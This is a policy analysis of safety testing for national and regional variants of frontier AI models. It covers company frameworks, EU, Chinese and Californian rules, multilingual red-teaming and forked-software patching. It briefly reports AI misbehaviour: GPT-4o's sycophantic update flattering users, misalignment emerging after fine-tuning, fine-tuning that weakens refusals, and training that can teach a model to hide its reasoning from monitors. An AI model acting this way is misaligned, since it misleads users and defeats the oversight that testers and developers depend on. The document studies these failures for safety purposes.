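OpenAI's strongest models no longer qualify for the exemption. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The safety of an Astra variant depends on safeguards, so it matters whether OpenAI's report on Astra's safeguards is still true of the variant. OpenAI expects that most deployments can reuse existing safeguards with little new stress-testing. That is reasonable for filters and account monitoring, which run outside the model, but less reasonable for the model's own refusals, which even harmless training can weaken. In ambiguous cases, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

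The framework does not cover political slant. OpenAI handles persuasion through its Model Spec and usage rules, so a government version could adopt an official line on every sensitive subject without triggering a new assessment under the framework.

The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement yet. Some new rules already apply. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for models at least as capable as Sol, the company now monitors all reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards good results) and all evaluations involving tools. If OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a national version of Sol, that training would be monitored even if the model gained no new abilities.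 Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, and OpenAI would need this extra computing for every such variant. However, the monitors target things like data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and would not detect a slanted history lesson.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of a newly deployed model only if that model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed for risks. Each report describes the models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a national version released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

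Coverage of a changed model might also be brief. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, if it can justify the grouping. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment is more than 60 pages long, and the section on models other than the two main ones is about one page. This is sensible if the other models are similar, but a reader would learn little about any one of them.

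The policy also requires Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A government contract for a national version would probably qualify, so at least one person at Anthropic should see the plan before it goes ahead. But this contract review doesn't require anyone to test the model.

Anthropic used to evaluate its models at fixed intervals. In 2024 it extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, after one round finished three days late. Anthropic also changes its rules often. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the third revision changed the conditions for analysing individual models between reports. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

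Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assessed a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. A regional variant that improved only in Estonian would probably not have been tested again under the 2025 rules, though three months of work on it might have triggered an evaluation under the 2024 ones. Version 3.1 has since replaced the 2025 text.

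### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models and adds more for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

The law treats a variant differently depending on who makes it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission counts anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of that model's lifecycle. If OpenAI makes a national version of its model, it has not created a new model under these guidelines, but it must keep assessing the risks of the existing one.

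A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model.

Few regional projects would come anywhere near this. A common estimate of training computing is

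C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 100 billion weights (an invented size), reaching 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 5.6 trillion tokens. The 5,000 maths problems that did so much damage to Llama's refusals would come to about a million tokens if each were 200 tokens long. That is less than a five-millionth of the threshold.

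The amount of computing used to change a model is therefore a poor measure of how much the change affects safety. It is easier to verify than most alternatives, and a threshold based on it exempts thousands of small firms from duties meant for AI developers. But the threshold would also exempt a firm that had used one graphics card to remove most of a model's refusals.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. They also want the original developer to test the base model on standard benchmarks, and whoever customises it to test the result in the setting where people will use it. If the base model remains available, testers can give both models the same prompt to see whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the modification.

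This arrangement suits projects with two parties, such as a ministry that adapts an open model. Hacker and Holweg argue that the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that come only from the customer's use of the model. They also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The prospect of paying damages might lead a modifier to test its model even when the AI Act doesn't require it to. If OpenAI makes the national version itself, it has both roles, and no second company has its own reason to test.

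A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out the details for systemic-risk models. Its Appendix 2.2 sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on quick capability benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

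This last condition covers more than capability. If a developer knows that Estonian training weakened the model's refusals of requests for help with weapons, it can't simply rely on the earlier assessment. But the condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that has never tested refusals in Estonian won't know whether the training weakened them.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain its compliance with EU and Californian law, shows how one company applies the Code. OpenAI will update a model's report to the EU if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether to update the report. It will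 not consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

OpenAI says it may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. These would be a good opportunity for a short test of each regional variant, but OpenAI does not commit to running them.

This document covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations, which the Preparedness Framework does not. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could be hard to arrange for a government's chatbot, because OpenAI may not be able to see how people use the system if the government hosts it and keeps the logs.

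### China and California

China's rules come closest to testing what a regional version changes. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A company that builds on a model somebody else has already filed can usually use a simpler local registration procedure. A foreign firm can rely on a local model that has been through the Chinese process, as Samsung does with Baidu's Ernie in its Chinese phones.

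The technical document *TC260-003* (2024) describes the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In random samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The provider must repeat its own assessment after an important update to the model. A national standard with largely the same tests took effect in November 2025.

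These tests measure what the model is willing to say as well as what it can do. But much of the testing is for political obedience, so a model could pass by avoiding criticism of the Communist Party and still give poor advice to someone in distress.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer decides what counts as substantial, but must explain in its public framework how it decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet this law, lists reasons for updating the EU report but doesn't give a separate test for when a modification is substantial under Californian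 law. New York's similar RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

### One national version under each set of rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its best model on 100 million tokens of textbooks and sample answers for one country's schools. The model's knowledge of biology and hacking stays the same, but it now complies with 8% of harmful requests in the local language, up from 2%. Nobody has measured this increase yet. (All the figures are invented.)

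| Rules | What triggers new work | Likely result for the school version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no safeguards report addresses | None if the original is below High; otherwise a judgement call |
| Anthropic's policy | A significantly more capable model, or the next regular report | A place in the next report, probably alongside the original |
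| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None |
| EU, original developer makes the version | Grounds to think the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds | At most a light check |
| EU, another company makes it | A third of the original training computing | No duties as a model provider |
| China, if the service were public there | A new service or an important update | A security assessment |
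| California | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Depends on the developer's definition |

The increase could go unnoticed without anyone breaking the American or European rules. China's refusal test might catch it. The test requires a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests. The original model refuses 98% and would usually pass, while the school version refuses only 92%. On a 300-question test, the school version would fail about 97% of the time, assuming the questions resemble the requests it has started to answer. Many of the Chinese questions concern politics and discrimination, so a model that had started answering harmful requests about drugs or self-harm could still pass.

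The developer may still test a changed model when these rules don't require it. The rules mostly concern catastrophes, and OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers many lesser harms. OpenAI also has a reason to check localised versions, because it made promises about them in February 2026. But outsiders can't tell from the frameworks whether OpenAI has run a particular test on a particular variant.

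### What companies have done with small changes

In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind disclosed "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the version it tested and the version it released. The summary in the model card did not mention them. Google DeepMind said its full reports on new flagships give more detail, and that for the purposes of its framework the last new flagship was Gemini 3.0 Pro. Elsewhere in the survey, it linked to the 3.1 Pro card as a description of the tests on "our last release of a new model". Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version of their latest flagship that they had tested.

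Google DeepMind commissioned outside groups, including Apollo Research, to test 3.1 Pro for several kinds of severe risk, and there is no sign that the late changes did any harm. But describing those changes as "minor" is weak reassurance, because two rounds of fine-tuning that both sound minor can do very different amounts of damage to refusals, as the film-review and maths experiments showed. A developer can find out which kind of change it has made by rerunning its refusal tests on the final version.

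OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework, in which it promises to publish results for "major deployments". That wording would allow OpenAI to make the same decision again.

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.1 without a system card was easy to defend on capability grounds, since the company already had stronger reasoning models. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, OpenAI published its scores and said it performed about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests. However, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the emergent misalignment experiments, had reported in April that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after training on insecure code. So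 two models with similar safety scores could respond very differently to the same further training. That matters to anyone choosing a shared model for national versions, and a standard system card might not have shown this difference.

The clearest failure involved an update that OpenAI did test. After the company changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad decisions and encouraged anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

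The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. By the end of the weekend the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It later added sycophancy tests and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

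A stricter trigger for retesting would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had already decided to test the update. OpenAI lacked the right test and gave too little weight to the people who had noticed the problem. The same could easily happen to a regional variant. If a ministry rated its answers during post-training, the variant could learn to please officials, and a test set designed for the shared model would probably not measure that.

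The quick recovery may be harder to repeat. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so a change in its personality became public knowledge within days. The Estonian app has far fewer users, and they might assume it was supposed to behave that way.

Some problems take longer to find, even in popular models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had disclosed one in May 2026: it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training. Researchers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI fixed the faulty rewards and found no clear evidence of damage. The fault was in the training process, so testing one more variant would have been a slow way to find it. Fixing the process protects all the variants that OpenAI trains afterwards.

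These cases don't show how often small changes go wrong. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If exactly one of the five was bad, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The public also hears about failures much more often than updates that worked. Light testing of small changes may well be a good use of limited staff, as long as it covers refusals and honesty in the language people will use.

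There seems to be no system card for the Estonian app or for any other regional version of a frontier model. The app may still have been tested, but without a card, outsiders can't compare its safety scores with those of the model it runs on.

### How Microsoft's red team chose what to test

Microsoft has had to divide one expert team among far more products than most AI developers have. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Some operations must therefore have covered more than one product.

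The team begins with what a system can do and where people will use it. Some attacks work only on models that are capable enough. For example, an attacker can hide a harmful request in an encoding called base64, but a small model may not be able to read it, so testing it for that attack is a waste of time. The setting matters as much as the model. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' medical records, and mistakes in the medical summaries are far more dangerous.

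By this standard, a regional variant could be a high or low priority for testing regardless of how much its weights had changed. The Estonian app may be only a set of instructions on top of an existing model, but its users are teenagers, some of whom will bring it serious personal problems. A version that drafts internal memos for civil servants could have had much more post-training and still be less urgent to test. Under the company frameworks, the memo-drafting version would tend to rank higher, if the two were ranked differently at all.

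Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score the answers, so its team can test more widely. The team still relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge answers in specialised fields. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that most AI safety research has been done in English and in Western settings, and that testing in other languages needs people who can work out what counts as harmful in those languages and cultures.

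One round of testing is often not enough, because a fix for one problem can create another. So Microsoft put its small Phi-3 models through several rounds of what it calls a break-fix cycle, in which red-teamers found failures, developers retrained the model, and the red-teamers attacked it again. A budget that covers only one round of testing for each regional variant would leave the fixes untested.

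The paper doesn't list the products the team turned down or report how many later caused trouble. It is good evidence that a skilled central team can serve many products by being selective, but it can't show how much risk remained in the products the team never reached.

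## Whether new regions bring their own testers and money

The main reply to the dilution worry is that the safety budget can grow as regions are added. A new country may bring a ministry that pays, experts who know what a harmful answer looks like there, and a national institute that tests AI models. These additions prevent dilution if they add at least as much testing as each existing variant already gets, and if the developer doesn't cut its own testing in response.

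Local testers clearly find faults that English tests miss. There is much less evidence that they keep testing a particular variant after a first round.

### From a government's payment to work on its variant

Government money helps safety only if someone sets part of it aside for testing. Estonia did this to some extent through the tutoring tests and ethics review in its partly state-funded school programme. OpenAI probably would not have written criteria for Estonian tutoring on its own, so this work adds to what the company already does.

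Much of the visible spending on national AI goes to computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018, but only two in South Asia and three in the Middle East and North Africa. These machines can run safety tests, but buying them doesn't add local testers.

Small national projects may have little money for testing. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, said it trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. Hiring one full-time tester for a year, at a hypothetical salary of $80,000, would add almost a third to that cost.

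The developer might also do less once somebody else is paying. In the earlier example with ten variants, each variant got 2 person-months of the developer's time. Suppose a ministry pays for 5 more on its own country's variant. If the developer keeps up its own work, that variant gets 7. If the developer moves its 2 person-months to the shared model, the variant gets 5 and all ten variants benefit slightly. Even if the developer spends the savings on sales, the country's variant gets 3 person-months more than before. The worst case is that the ministry and the developer each assume the other has tested the app. A contract that lists who runs which tests would prevent that.

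### Local experts in Singapore's challenges

The clearest trial of local expertise was run in late 2024 by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and the regional model SEA-LION.

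Before the challenge, the specialists held workshops to decide which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries, and India's group added caste. The specialists then wrote to the models as ordinary users, not attackers, in English and in their own languages. In half a day they submitted 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Of these, 86.1% had taken a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective at drawing out biased answers.

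About 69% of the accepted answers were in regional languages. IMDA cautions that the testers' language skills affected this figure. The counts also don't show how often the models are biased, because testers submitted only answers they considered failures.

The next edition looked at apps that leak private data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) had over 80 participants from 14 countries. In one comparison, extracting a secret from an app in English took more than an hour and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the same app revealed the secret as soon as a tester asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single example, and luck may have played a part, since the apps sometimes answered the same prompt differently.

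Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar took part through an academy, a ministry and a university, so a country can supply testers without a national AI institute. But these were short events, and IMDA calls human red-teaming and annotation "very resource-intensive". IMDA wants to turn the results into automated tests.

### What the national institutes tested together

Ten governments and public bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026), the British member, lists the others as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The network has published three joint exercises.

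The second, in February 2025, was about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, and translated them into nine other languages, some only in part. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and then each institute's own speakers did too.

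On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, and only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 for the other.

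The human judges were essential because the judge model often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Each fully translated language produced about 1,400 answers, which would take 70 hours to read at three minutes each (an illustrative figure). The institutes contributed this labour in addition to any testing Mistral and Google had done.

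In July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks per language, in nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One of the two models tested passed 33 to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35%. The agents were not consistently safer in English. The low pass rates partly reflect incompetence, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by using a tool wrongly. The two judge models disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

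The report names 70 contributors, whose expertise no developer had to hire. But they were studying testing methods more than certifying models, and they ran each combination of model and language only once. None of the three exercises tested a national version of a frontier company's model, so they can reveal shared defects that appear in Korean or Kiswahili, but not faults that a company introduced while making a Korean or Kenyan variant.

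### How a fault found in one country gets fixed in others

A tester in Nairobi might find that a model warns the user in Kiswahili and then explains how to commit the crime. The developer can then check whether this happens elsewhere. Vij and colleagues saw the same pattern in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and in some English answers about privacy. Training the shared model to treat such answers as failures would improve every variant later made from it. If the fault came from the Kenyan version's system prompt, fixing the prompt would improve only that version.

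Local testing can make a model safer only if the findings reach the developer, with examples. The joint exercise produced a list of lessons for developers and made its test prompts public. It is unclear whether Mistral or Google changed anything as a result. The report also gives each score without naming the model, so outsiders can't easily check whether a later version improved.

Sharing test results may become more routine. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has published. Google and the US government did not sign. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. An Estonian tester could then look up what Kenyan testers had found. But the declaration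 concentrates on dangerous misuse and loss of control, so the repository may never include errors such as a model giving the wrong emergency number.

Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information about frontier AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### When institutes repeat each other's tests

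It is worth paying for several institutes to run some of the same tests, because comparing results can expose errors. In the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore first got a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the US. When the teams compared their code, they found differences in how their programs read the answers and in the maximum answer length. Singapore, which might never have noticed the problem if it had worked alone, then corrected its score to 96.2%.

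On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. The American team scored highest and had spent more time improving its instructions to the model. A ministry that compares its variant's score with another institute's score for the shared model could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of the regional changes.

Beyond such checks, repeating the same tests adds little. Two teams that each find 40% of a model's faults will find 64% between them if they search independently, but only 40% if they run the same prompts. The joint exercises relied heavily on public test sets that a developer can run itself. The translations and native speakers' judgements were more valuable.

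The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now publishes shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which should make results easier to compare. Several institutes also use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. But institutes that use the same methods and prompts will tend to miss the same faults. The second exercise had a better arrangement, in which one institute ran the tests and each of the others concentrated on the languages it knew.

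### Countries without their own testers

Many of the countries that make AI deals aren't in the network. Stanford HAI lists the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway as partners in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Of these, only Britain and South Korea are members of the network. The others may still have testers. For example, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was a partner in both Singapore challenges.

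Even members differ in what they can do alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of every institute in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya went from judging Kiswahili answers to writing ten fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though that may have been their choice.

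Whose computers run the model makes little difference to a single round of testing, but it matters more when the model changes and somebody has to repeat the test. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. All twelve African evaluation projects they studied depended on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits. A developer may keep updating a national variant every few months for years after such a project has ended.

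Hardware isn't always the obstacle. One of the twelve projects, a Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card. The African co-authors got credit for collecting images, but people elsewhere designed and analysed the study.

A rough check of a chatbot can be cheap as well. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a two-hour test that runs on a laptop. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 to the same requests in five other languages (9.3% of 375). Small models did the translating and judging, so native speakers would need to confirm the result. A ministry with no testing budget could still use the test to decide where to look first.

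Even a strong institute can have trouble getting access to models. The British institute had about 50 technical staff, according to the 2025 estimate of the safety field. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *US reverses course on Britain's testing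 of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the US government dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

A government that buys its own variant has leverage that the British institute lacks. It can make access for its testers a condition of the purchase, including access to each update before citizens get it.

### Harms that a government may not test for

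A government that pays for testing also helps decide what counts as a fault. If the UAE wants a chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line, its testers could pass slanted answers and fail balanced ones. China's required tests already reward political obedience. More of this kind of testing would make the slant more reliable. The same testers could still do useful work on fraud, self-harm or leaks of private data, where the government and its citizens mostly want the same thing.

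Omissions can be less deliberate. The list of biases in Singapore's first challenge included sexual orientation and disability, but none of the nine countries put either in its top three. That may have been reasonable with only three choices, and academic experts helped with the ranking. Still, automated tests built from the results would barely cover either subject unless someone added it.

Outsiders can partly make up for this if the variant is public, because journalists, emigrants and foreign universities can question it from abroad. They can't question a system that only civil servants use, so almost nothing can replace the developer's own tests of whether the system is politically honest. But the developer has a commercial reason not to upset the customer.

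### Whether variants protect against a single point of failure

Another argument is that regional variants make the world safer even if each one gets less testing, because when everybody uses one model, a single fault affects them all at once. This is the monoculture argument, by analogy with a disease that can destroy a region's harvest when every farm grows the same crop.

Suppose any new model has a 10% chance of containing a particular serious fault. If ten countries share one model, there is a 10% chance that all ten have the fault. If each has an independently built model, the expected number of affected countries is still one, but the chance that all ten are affected falls to one in ten billion, while the chance that at least one is affected rises to 65%.

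Ten separate models are therefore better when simultaneous failures would do much more harm than scattered ones, for instance if hospitals in every country lost the same tool on the same day and no country could help another. They are worse when an attacker needs only one weak model to cause the harm, because the attacker can pick the weakest.

Variants of one shared model give much less protection. As an invented example, suppose the shared model has an 8% chance of containing the fault, and each regional change adds about 2%. The chance that all ten countries are affected falls only from 10% to 8%, so most of the monoculture risk remains. The chance that at least one is affected rises from 10% to about 25%, because each regional change creates a new place for faults to appear.

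How independent a regional variant is depends heavily on the type of change. A local filter can stop a shared defect from reaching users in one country, and post-training can remove the defect altogether, though perhaps by accident. Replacing the model, as Samsung did in China, gives the most independence.

Models from different companies can fail quite differently. In Vij's tests, the two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, so the choice between them would matter a lot for Kenya's schools. But companies train on similar text and use similar methods, so their models are unlikely to be as independent as the ten in the calculation.

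National labels can also make models look more independent than they are. Thailand's Typhoon and Sweden's Nordic-Llama3 both come from the same Llama model. Gordon reports that the Chinese company MiniMax built the Arabic model that Saudi Arabia's Humain released in September 2026, and expects free Chinese models to help more countries make their own. If ten governments adapt the same free model, their versions share its defects, much as ten versions of ChatGPT would. But OpenAI could correct all ten versions of ChatGPT itself, whereas each government would have to learn of the fix and apply it.

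## What happened to security fixes in forked software

A fork is a copy of a software project that people develop separately from the original. Programmers who maintain forks often have to add other people's fixes to their own copies, as do governments that adapt a free AI model. Over 40% of the projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, are forks, according to *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025).

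When the original software's developers fix a security flaw, a fork that copied the flawed code stays vulnerable until someone applies the fix there too. A fork may miss a patch because its maintainers have too little time, have never heard of the fix, or have abandoned the project. Lack of time is the closest match to a diluted safety budget.

### The path of one fix

Android phones run modified versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues traced how the fix for one kernel flaw reached these phones. The flaw, listed as CVE-2019-2215 in the public register of known vulnerabilities, could give an attacker full control of a phone.

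Linux developers fixed the flaw on 1 February 2018, and Google added the fix to its Android kernel five days later. Qualcomm, which makes the chips in many phones, keeps separate kernels for different Android releases. It regularly merged all of Google's changes into its Android 9 kernel, which had the fix by 7 March. It added only selected fixes to its Android 8 kernel, which still lacked this one when support ended in January 2020. A Samsung Galaxy S8 running Android 8 was therefore vulnerable until its owner upgraded to Android 9, though Samsung didn't know that the upgrade included the fix.

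Google didn't announce the flaw in its security bulletin until October 2019, 20 months after the fix became public. By convention, Linux developers don't label security fixes, so this one looked like any other change.

Once someone notices a fix, they have to judge whether the fork needs it. *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw that let attackers exhaust the memory of computers running Bitcoin. Bitcoin's developers fixed it by deleting a function. Dogecoin, a fork, still had the function, so the researchers' detection tool flagged it as vulnerable. Only a close reading of the code showed that Dogecoin had never copied the variable whose growth used up the memory, and so didn't need the fix.

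A fix that is relevant to a fork may still not fit its code, because the fork's developers have moved or rewritten the surrounding code. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) addresses this problem, using missed fixes from 14 pairs of active projects. *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) presents a tool that puts the faulty and corrected code side by side, because a text list of missed patches does little to show developers where each one belongs.

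The original fix can also be incomplete. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines flaws that needed several patches, in some cases because the first patch didn't fix similar code elsewhere. A fork that adopts only the first patch is still partly vulnerable.

Testing and release come last. A phone maker adds its own changes to an update, runs compatibility tests, and may wait for a mobile carrier's approval if the phone is sold under that carrier's brand. Much of this work must be repeated for every fork.

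### Missed patches in active projects

*PaReco*, by Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues, looked for missed patches in 182 pairs of original projects and forks with recent updates. The program took each bug fix from one project and searched the other's current code for the faulty lines and the corrected ones.

The originals had 7,381 fixes. The program couldn't assess most of them, usually because it couldn't read the programming language or the fork didn't have the file that the fix changed. About 1,200 others didn't seem to apply. That left 2,111 fixes with matching code in the fork. The forks had missed 957 of these (45%), adopted 92 in part and had the other 1,062. The share missed is far higher than the one in ten assumed in the earlier ten-variant example.

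Across both directions, the missed and partial fixes had been available for a median of 27 weeks when the researchers collected the data in 2021. The eventual delays must be longer, since the forks still lacked these fixes at that point.

These were ordinary bug fixes, though, and the paper's example only removes a compiler warning. They were also concentrated in a few forks. The program found no missed patches in 110 of the 182 forks, while two forks accounted for 383 of the 957 missed patches.

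The projects were active, so abandonment is an unlikely explanation. Poor communication is more plausible, because 89% of the pairs had no maintainers in common. For the 1,062 fixes present in both projects, the forks' developers may have solved the same problems again, but the program couldn't distinguish a rewritten fix from a copied one. The study didn't measure staff time, so it can't show that each fork received less effort than the original.

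*Reuse and Maintenance Practices among Divergent Forks in Three Software Ecosystems* (Businge, Openja and colleagues, 2022) measured how often any code moves between originals and forks. It covered 38 families of Android apps, 526 of .NET packages and 8,837 of JavaScript packages, and included only pairs in which both the original and the fork were published products. Developers had merged batches of changes directly in 33% of Android pairs, 18% of .NET pairs and 11% of JavaScript pairs. They had copied individual changes, the usual way to take only a security fix, in 9%, 2.5% and 0.9% of pairs, respectively.

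This is evidence that forks and originals communicate little, and 82% of the forks had different owners from the originals. It isn't evidence that the forks are unsafe, because a fork may not need the original's changes, and some ways of copying code leave no trace. In an earlier survey that Ramkisoen and colleagues cite, fork developers often said that the two projects had nothing to share, but the missed patches suggest that some of those developers were wrong.

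### What maintainers did when someone told them

Yi and colleagues checked whether 16 forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum had adopted 38 security fixes from the originals, and reported the missing ones. The replies to those reports help distinguish between possible reasons the fixes were absent.

The study found 110 unfixed flaws in 13 of the forks. The Bitcoin forks had fixed 119 inherited flaws and left 104 unfixed, while the Ethereum forks had fixed 19 and left six. Dogecoin, then worth over $40 billion, had fixed one and left 16, though a coin's market value doesn't show how much money its developers have for maintenance. Bitcoin's own developers released 80% of the fixes within 200 days. Of the six Bitcoin forks with enough data, four had released fewer than 20% by then.

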